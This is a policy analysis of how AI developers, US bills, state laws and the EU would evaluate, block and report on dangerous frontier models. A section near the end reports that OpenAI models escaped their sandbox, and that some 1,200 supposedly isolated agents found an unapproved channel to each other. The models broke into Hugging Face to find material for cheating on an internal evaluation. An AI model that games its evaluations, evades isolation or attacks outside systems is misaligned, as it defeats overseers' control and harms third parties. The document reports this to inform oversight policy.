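Private evaluators have moved from testing single models towards examining companies. OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to assess GPT-5 for dangers including deception and offensive hacking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR stated that nothing redacted from the published version was important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report.

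In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's position is stronger than it was in the test of Opus 5.5, when Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

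OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A short delay may be necessary while engineers repair a flaw, but if a delay lasts until after a release, customers have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the findings.

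The White House has asked for auditors as well as evaluators. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord in which companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have now agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could start work a month before there are standards to check, and there is no deadline for completing the audit.

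All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Nguyen and colleagues note that a company usually grants access under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. They propose multi-year agreements covering both access and funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome report.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's annual audits, because the developer would hire and pay the auditor. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

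A company that can choose among evaluators is more likely to get a dangerous model cleared, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of mistakenly clearing a model that is too dangerous to release. A company with one randomly assigned evaluator has a 20% chance of getting a favourable report. If it can quietly consult three evaluators whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best result, that chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

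Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund, along with financial disclosures and waiting periods before an evaluator's staff could join a developer. These measures address the problem directly, but Anthropic presents most of them as options. Its firm requirement is that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. A lawmaker could adopt that requirement and still let the company choose and pay its evaluator.

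OpenAI proposes that CAISI certify technical assessors and give grants to new ones. Certification can exclude incompetent assessors, but it does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one that qualifies. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them.

Both remedies need more evaluators than exist now. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its pilot also covered Google and Meta. If lawmakers required random assignment now, companies would keep getting the same few organisations, and a mistake in one evaluator's methods could affect several companies at once.

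Khan therefore asks why the government should create a profession of private assessors. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, without being paid by the companies and with easier access to classified data. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may be reasonable as the number of models grows. Her argument about the number of companies is persuasive, but CAISI would need far more money and staff, and stronger protection from political interference, before it could take over the work. OpenAI's plan would also require more spending on CAISI, since it relies on CAISI both to test models and to certify the assessors.

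Who writes the test is a separate question from who pays the evaluator. OpenAI would have CAISI formally write the methods for measuring self-improvement, but developers would help design them and supply many of the measurements. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". She would still let the companies contribute, because they employ most of the people who understand the systems, but would leave the final text to the public body.

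Google relies on independent directors and federal oversight to limit the industry's influence. It does not say how many of the FARO's directors would be independent, whereas FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry. Even a public majority may not be enough, since Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that public members' priorities can shift towards the industry's over time. They would instead let companies pay for shared testing tools but use only non-industry funds to define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Under that rule, the mainly industry-funded bodies that Google and Hassabis propose could not write the standards, though they could still build and maintain the tools.

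## What would happen when a model fails its tests

Suppose a developer has finished a model called Gamma and plans to release it in two weeks. An outside evaluator tests Gamma with its safeguards on and concludes that it could still help a small team of biologists make a dangerous pathogen. The developer thinks its filters are better than the evaluator believes, and a rival is about to launch a similar model. A developer that accepted the finding would probably hold Gamma back whatever the law required, but this one wants to go ahead.

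### Gamma under the four proposals

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would decide whether to release Gamma. CAISI would evaluate the model and recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer could launch on schedule if it published CAISI's findings and explained its response. OpenAI also wants companies to use "appropriate safeguards" and face enforceable consequences if they fail to meet their safety obligations, so the government might argue afterwards that releasing Gamma was illegal. But OpenAI doesn't say who would decide which safeguards are appropriate. Its proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated systems might not apply, because Gamma has been evaluated.

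Anthropic sets out a system in which a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or outside evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the risk assessment or outside evaluation found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

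The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Of the grounds for acting, only the last depends on how dangerous a model is, and the words "as deployed" do not clearly cover Gamma, which the developer has not released. On a literal reading, the agency might have to wait for the launch before restricting access, which would be too late if the developer had published the weights. Anthropic wants a way to block or deter the deployment of such models, so a legislator adopting its framework would have good reason to change the wording.

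Google's white paper would have the developer attest before release that it had followed its own safety framework, so the outcome would depend largely on that framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model that an outside evaluator considered too dangerous, the developer could not truthfully attest. But a framework can leave the final decision to the company, as Anthropic's does. A developer with a similar rule could record its disagreement with the evaluator, attest in good faith and release Gamma. An auditor might not review the decision until months later.

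Under Hassabis's proposal, the consequences of failing would change over time. While the scheme was voluntary, the developer could share Gamma with the standards body for up to 30 days, learn that it had failed and release it anyway. Once models had to pass before deployment in the United States, the developer could not launch Gamma there. The developer could still launch it abroad, and if it published the weights, people in the United States could download them.

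### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. OpenAI wants to protect iterative deployment, in which a company releases models in small steps and learns from how people use them. Khan objects that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic", since a model can go on sale just because the regulator was too busy to test it.

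Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model, and five developers submit models on the same day. Under OpenAI's rule, CAISI would finish two evaluations, and the other three models could go on sale without one. If the law instead forbade release without an evaluation, CAISI would finish the fifth model on day 90, after its developer had waited two months for the evaluation to start. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release. With one 30-day extension, CAISI would finish four of the five and could leave the least worrying model until last.

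The default also affects whether developers have a reason to want CAISI well funded. A shortage of staff costs them nothing if a missed deadline means automatic release. If they have to wait instead, they lose money every week and will probably lobby Congress for a bigger CAISI budget.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in the state laws (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such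 a risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

If a model failed its tests, Commerce could not block it without a court order. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, points out that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

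The October draft of the bill broadly represents the proposals in Anthropic's June framework, as the company's spokesperson said, but it makes a model harder to block. The framework offered court enforcement as one of several options that legislators could "mix and match", and another was an agency that imposed remedies directly. It also suggested that the agency should act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. One of those violations was an adverse finding by an evaluator, so the report on Gamma could have been enough to start a case. Under the October draft, Commerce would have to establish the danger again from the beginning, and Gamma's developer plans to launch in two weeks.

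Hashim reports two further weaknesses in the draft. It would let evaluators certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than under existing law. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress first enacted a rigorous federal system. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research than those in the main House bill.

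### Whether OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI once supported a stronger power than any in its 2026 blueprint. According to CSIS, the company openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023. A licensing authority can refuse a licence, a power OpenAI did not want CAISI to have in June 2026.

In September, Lehane asked for mandatory national rules. The blueprint had already called for mandatory evaluations, so the bigger change was that he wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. He wrote that if a company could not meet them without slowing the growth of its models' capabilities, safety should come first. He promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but he did not propose giving an agency the power to order it to do so.

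Six days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. At a meeting with lawmakers, Lehane had endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits. OpenAI had already asked for annual audits in its own blueprint, but now it backed them in an actual bill. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, and OpenAI's support for the audits does not show that it accepts this power. Lehane did write that the company would support serious proposals even when they were not exactly what it would have designed. By September, OpenAI had moved closer to accepting outside limits on development, but it had not clearly accepted a government veto.

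### What the federal government has adopted

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A developer that expected Gamma to fail could decline the review.

The September accord, with its external auditors and board committees, is also voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force set the 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors. A company that missed the deadline would break a public promise but face no legal penalty under the accord. In Gamma's case, the accord could at most put the auditor's concerns before the company's directors, who could choose to stop the launch.

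The administration seems to have had more influence over releases than these documents suggest. A new Senate bill would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, developers have been waiting for permission that the executive order does not require. An informal hold like this could stop Gamma's release, but the developer might never learn which test the model had failed or how to appeal.

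Many outside groups want firmer rules. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking Congress to let the government set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

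### The FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The bill they introduced in July added emergency orders. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance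 is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic that precisely, so two competent evaluators could easily reach opposite conclusions.

If Gamma failed without posing an imminent danger, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix the problem. The evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and Commerce would receive the plan and the evaluator's judgment within 30 days of the original report. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report. Fines at this stage would apply to failures such as denying the evaluator access or not responding. The list of such failures does not include leaving the problem unfixed, although Commerce would have to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

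The maximum fine is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The bill's category for the largest developers starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation would take about a fifth of its revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would take about 2%. Anthropic's June framework would avoid this problem by scaling penalties with global revenue and raising them for repeat violations.

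If the evaluator decided that Gamma posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could cover only some users or purposes, such as keeping Gamma off the public market while letting vaccine researchers use it. It could also allow a release only with specified safeguards. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would normally cover modified versions of the model. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the order and identify any corrective action that could remove the risk.

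The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must be close even if the harm is not. The Secretary could argue that Gamma posed a present risk because anyone could misuse it from the day of its release, even if nobody was yet planning an attack. This makes the power much more useful for preventing harm and gives the Secretary more room for interpretation than the word "imminent" suggests.

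Emergency orders could apply to any developer that trained a model above the bill's compute threshold, but only the largest developers would need a licensed evaluator. If a start-up had built Gamma, there might be no evaluator to warn the Secretary of the danger.

### SAFE AI and MONITOR

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws.

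The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If Gamma failed, the result would come from officials applying a public standard, so its developer could not dismiss it as one evaluator's opinion. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

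CAISI could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. For example, it might bar a developer from more than tripling its training compute in a year. Such a limit could apply even if every model passed its tests. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

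They see timing as the main weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. At its pace this autumn, Anthropic would release more than 20 models before the routine tests began.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Gamma could not launch without that approval, so the government would not have to win a dispute with its developer to stop the launch. Private verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

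| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In place | Developer agrees to a review | None for declining |
| September accord and SI Force deadline | Voluntary | External auditor due by 31 December | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In House committees; Trahan has revised it | Imminent catastrophic risk; failure to meet audit or reporting duties | Emergency order; up to $1 million per violation per day |
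| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unacceptable danger; violation of the bill's requirements | Blocked release; civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate | Release of a covered model without approval | No lawful release until approved |

None of the three is close to becoming law. This Congress ends in early January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described an earlier Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiations had stalled.

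### The European Union's powers

The EU already has the kind of power that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

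The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so Gamma could go on sale in Europe before the Commission had examined it. But a developer that then refused to comply could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. At $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation, fines would take more than three years to reach a similar sum.

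A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. In its blueprint, OpenAI cites American companies' support for the code as one foundation Congress could build on.

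### An adviser or a gatekeeper

Khan describes an evaluator that cannot withhold permission as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". If CAISI published its finding on Gamma, large customers might stay away and directors might back down. That pressure may be enough for moderate risks. For a pathogen, publishing a warning while the model is still on sale could make matters worse, because attackers would also learn which model to try. Khan argues that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo the worst cases.

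An evaluator whose report could cost a company billions of dollars will be under heavy pressure to be certain before calling a model dangerous, while one who only gives advice can raise doubts earlier. This is a reason to separate the evaluator's job from the decision to block a model, as the FRONTIER Act does, but not to leave that decision to the developer.

The risk of political favouritism is harder to address. Suppose Gamma and a rival model have the same test results, and Gamma's developer has criticised the president. A Commerce Secretary with a veto could suspend Gamma and let the rival through. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Hashim describes it as a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and thinks that experience shaped its draft bill. The FRONTIER Act's July text offers only partial protection. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and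 consult the department's under secretary for AI security, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. A technical assessment is compulsory only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the question, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by publishing none.

Even without a formal veto, officials could favour one company over another. If the administration is already holding up releases informally, it can do this without giving reasons or facing a judge. A statute could require officials to give reasons and make their decisions subject to judicial review. Anthropic's June framework suggests suitable terms: the agency would hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and a developer could challenge its decisions through a fast-track judicial review.

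The amount of delay depends on which kind of veto Congress chooses. If a developer releases ten models a year and each waits 30 days for a licence, the waits add up to 300 days. If the government can only block models that an evaluator has flagged, and it holds one of the ten for 60 days, the total is 60. Delay does harm, especially when a new model could help defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. Licensing partly makes up for its delays because every model is examined, including those that nobody had thought to flag.

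Requiring full court proceedings before a model could be blocked would protect developers best, but the proceedings could easily last longer than the two weeks before Gamma's launch. Anthropic's June framework contains a better compromise, which its October draft appears to have dropped. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, the agency could act at once, and its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. A developer with a safe model would lose a few weeks of sales, and an official acting out of spite would soon have to defend the order before a judge. Congress could strengthen this compromise by requiring a technical assessment for every order, whether or not the Secretary had published any methods.

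## Protections that start from harm: incident reports, liability and existing law

A model can pass every test before release and still help someone do harm. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to help break into a hospital's computers, and three patients are injured because staff cannot open their records.

Incident reporting begins when the developer learns of the attack and checks whether it fits the legal definition of a reportable incident. If it does, the developer must tell a government agency before a deadline, and the agency can warn other hospitals or alert the police. The main use of a report is to prevent a second attack, and it does not compensate anyone harmed by the first.

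Liability gives the victims a way to recover their losses. The hospital or a patient can sue the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer was careless, that its carelessness contributed to the damage, and how much the damage cost. The developer may reply that the gang is to blame, or that the gang could have done the same damage without the chatbot.

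Under existing criminal law, a gang that breaks into a hospital's network commits a crime whatever software it uses. Prosecutors don't need an AI statute to charge the attackers, but they do need to find them.

### Google's two tracks

Google's proposed industry-funded regulator would oversee frontier models, using benchmarks and audits. For everyday products such as chatbots, Google would have Congress rely on existing consumer protection, privacy and copyright laws, and amend them where AI exposes a gap. Google reasons that using AI does not make an illegal act legal.

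Google's position on copyright illustrates its proposal to regulate "outputs, not inputs". It argues that training a model on public web pages is fair use, and that the law should instead address whether a particular image or passage copies an existing work. Under this rule, a photographer could not successfully sue over the use of her pictures to train a model, though she could tag her website to keep them out of future training. If the model produced a near-copy of one of her photographs, she could send a notice and have it taken down. The rule is workable, and it also benefits Google as a company that trains models on the web.

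Some of Google's proposals for everyday AI would regulate how companies build their products. For example, Google wants federal law to require companies to take reasonable measures to put machine-readable watermarks on AI-generated material, including harmless pictures as well as deceptive ones.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in a podcast interview (Frazier and Walker, *Scaling Laws*, 2026) that a model with certain capabilities would move into the frontier regime, while existing law would be the foundation for everything else. The white paper describes everyday applications as running on less capable models, but companies also sell their strongest models as consumer chatbots, so the two tracks overlap more than Walker's description suggests. If a homework chatbot ran on a frontier model, the new regulator would oversee the model's biology safeguards but would have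 no obvious authority over how the chatbot talked to a 13-year-old. A sensible law would apply both sets of rules to the same product.

### Children and companion chatbots

Google is most specific about child safety. Its proposal would require chatbot companies to take reasonable measures to keep a disclaimer on screen, remind children regularly that the chatbot isn't a person, filter out sexual and romantic content, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. It would also ban unpredictable rewards and game-like features that lead children into unhealthy habits. If a user raised suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show crisis resources, in coordination with lifeline services.

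These duties would apply before any particular child came to harm. They still count as harm-linked protection because each targets a specific harmful use and none depends on how capable the model is. A capability threshold would help little here, because a companion chatbot can make a lonely teenager dependent on it without any skill at hacking or biology, and a small, cheap model may do this as well as a large one.

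On 9 September, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for SB 1119, a California bill on the same subject that the legislature had already passed. The bill would require age assurance (a check on how old a user is), risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls, and safeguards against harmful content for children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.

Google's list mostly concerns how the product behaves, and SB 1119 adds checks on the company. Suppose an app rewards users with a "streak" for talking to a chatbot every day. Google's ban would protect a 13-year-old only if the company knew her age, and the white paper does not list age checks among its requirements. An auditor could catch a company that kept the streaks after the ban. The drawback of age assurance is that adults may also have to hand over more personal data to prove their age.

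The companies also disagree about who should make these rules. Google wants a federal law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety but leave youth protection to the states, so it too treats the two subjects separately.

### The case for regulating use alone

Google limits its "outputs, not inputs" approach to everyday AI. The same reasoning could extend to every model, so that the law would punish harmful uses without regulating model development.

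There is a good case for basing protections on harm. The same model can help a nurse check a dose and help a fraudster write to her patients, and a regulator can't predict from the model which will happen. Fraud, by contrast, has a legal definition that courts have refined over a long time. A law against fraud applies whether the model used is small, open-weight, foreign or frontier, so nobody has to keep updating a compute threshold or worry about what falls below it. It also costs nothing to a start-up whose customers do no harm. Prosecutors must prove wrongdoing, whereas a regulator with power over development can delay a useful product because of a danger that may never arise.

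Rules aimed at use can also prevent some disasters, if an attacker has to take a step that the law controls. AB 1864, another California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of benchtop DNA-making machines, to follow federal screening standards. Someone who had designed a pathogen would still have to get the order past that screening, whether the design came from an unregulated model or a textbook.

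But most harmful uses have no such step, so the approach depends on finding somebody to punish. A fraudster may live in a country that will not extradite him, and a person willing to release a pathogen may not fear prison.

### Harms with no single violation

Gondwe (2026), a journalism scholar, objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. Many of AI's effects instead build up gradually, through decisions shared among several companies and software tools. For example, a manager might use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision may look minor, but together they change who holds power at work, and a worker who loses out may be unable to identify any single decision that broke the law.

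Existing law can address some harms that no individual can prove. Suppose a hiring tool gives interviews to 45% of male applicants and 30% of equally qualified women. No individual woman can prove that she would have got an interview from an unbiased tool, but the group figures are evidence of discrimination, and courts have long accepted such evidence in employment cases. The applicants would still need to get the figures from the employer.

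In Gondwe's other example, which is harder to address, chatbots and search engines summarise a local newsroom's reporting, so fewer people visit its website and its advertising income falls. If the summaries never copy an article, there is no violation under Google's approach to copyright, so better evidence would not help the newsroom. A capability threshold would also miss the harm, because a model needs no dangerous ability to summarise the news.

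Google's reply includes testing commercial partnerships with websites whose content helps its AI give accurate, up-to-date answers, and it pays for some specialised material. Gondwe objects that voluntary deals don't settle what rights creators can enforce, and that a large media company can negotiate far better terms than a freelance journalist. He wants regulators to consider whether creators can bargain collectively and who can appeal against automated decisions. A right of appeal would let the worker in his first example challenge a decision without first proving it was illegal.

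Google also suggests that the federal government might strengthen unemployment insurance and help people back into work if evidence showed that AI was raising unemployment. Workers could then claim support without proving which company's model had caused them to lose their jobs. Congress could design similar protections for other diffuse harms, but someone would have to measure the harm first, and Gondwe warns that a technology may be deeply embedded by the time a pattern of harm is visible.

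### What developers would have to report

California and New York use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident, according to the texts published by AGORA and the New York State Senate. A developer must report an event if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm;
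- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The hospital attack would probably not qualify, because the gang stole no weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and three injuries are far below the laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

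The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators amended the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by counting certain kinds of incident only if they result in harm. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

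Anthropic proposes nearly the same definition, except that a developer would have to report the theft of a covered model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. Suppose spies copy a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer would have to tell the government within 15 days. Under the California and New York definitions, the developer has to report the theft only after it has led to a death or an injury, and by then the thieves could have removed the model's refusal training and passed on copies.

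OpenAI's blueprint lists incidents related to the risks in its framework, "dangerous model behavior" and unauthorised access to sensitive weights. These categories are broad enough to include the hospital attack, but OpenAI does not define them and limits the reporting duty to deployed models. Khan cites a discouraging precedent, the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

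The deadlines also differ. For Illinois, the table relies on Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | If life is in imminent danger | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Finding that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
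| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Anthropic | 15 days | Discovery, or facts that support a reasonable belief | No separate deadline | A designated federal agency |
| OpenAI | None given | None given | None given | Not named |

In the three states, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

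When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on 1 March engineers have good reason to believe a reportable incident has happened, and an investigation confirms it on 20 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March, and Anthropic's rule would require one by 16 March. California's period runs from the discovery of the incident, so a developer could argue that it had until 4 April. Fifteen days is reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but too long if thieves are already using a stolen model. Lawmakers who adopt Anthropic's framework should add the states' 24-hour rule.

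### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 tested these definitions. Several of the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company autonomously. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate structure, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found an unapproved way to communicate. It adds that OpenAI described the episode as a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

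Nobody was injured in the break-in, and no one stole OpenAI's weights. According to KQED, California's law did not require the company to report the incident. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

The fourth part of the California definition comes closest. The agents had got around OpenAI's isolation, and the exception for tests would not apply if the evaluation was not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that using an unapproved channel is different from deceiving the company, and that breaking into one website does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definition would raise the same questions, and so would Anthropic's, because it differs from the state laws only on weights.

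OpenAI's June proposal would probably not have required a report either. The agents were in an internal evaluation, so the duty to report would have applied only if the models involved also counted as deployed, for instance because customers were already using them. OpenAI disclosed the incident seven weeks after publishing the proposal.

California might still have learned something from the confidential summaries that large developers must send the state, normally every three months, on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries cover the company's own assessments and could arrive long after an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company need not tell the state's emergency office even about a specific and substantial danger to the public. A near miss in California can therefore remain largely private.

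OpenAI then asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. In September, Lehane added that a developer should promptly notify the victim in writing whenever its model bypasses another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

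This rule fits the Hugging Face case well but may be too narrow, because it covers little besides break-ins at other organisations. A model that uploaded a malicious program to a public code library, where anyone can post, might not trigger the duty, because it would not have needed to defeat anyone's security. The notice would also go to the victim, so a government agency might never see it. OpenAI supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but says it is still working out which ones. Its request also has a commercial side, though that does not make the duty a bad idea. Fortune reports that OpenAI had already done "substantial engineering work" to strengthen security in training and evaluation, so a legal duty to monitor would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not started.

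A wider definition would bring in more unimportant reports. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test sessions a week and its monitors flag one in every thousand because a model tried something it shouldn't have. If every flag required a report, the agency would get 100 a week from that company and could easily overlook a serious one. A better rule would require a quick report whenever a model entered an outside system or escaped its test environment, and a periodic summary of failed attempts. Even this rule would miss a great deal with open-weight models because, as Khan observes, the developer cannot see what happens once people have downloaded the weights.

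The break-in also creates a problem for proposals to regulate only harmful use. No user had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. Hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break into a system, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI intended to. Google acknowledges that AI raises new questions about how to determine intent and assign responsibility. Until legislators or courts answer those questions, a law against misuse may apply to a person who directs an attack but not to a developer whose model attacks on its own.

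### Liability after the damage

Hugging Face could try to sue OpenAI without proving a crime, because a negligence claim requires carelessness, not intent. How well such claims work in future depends partly on whether complying with a safety law protects a developer from them.
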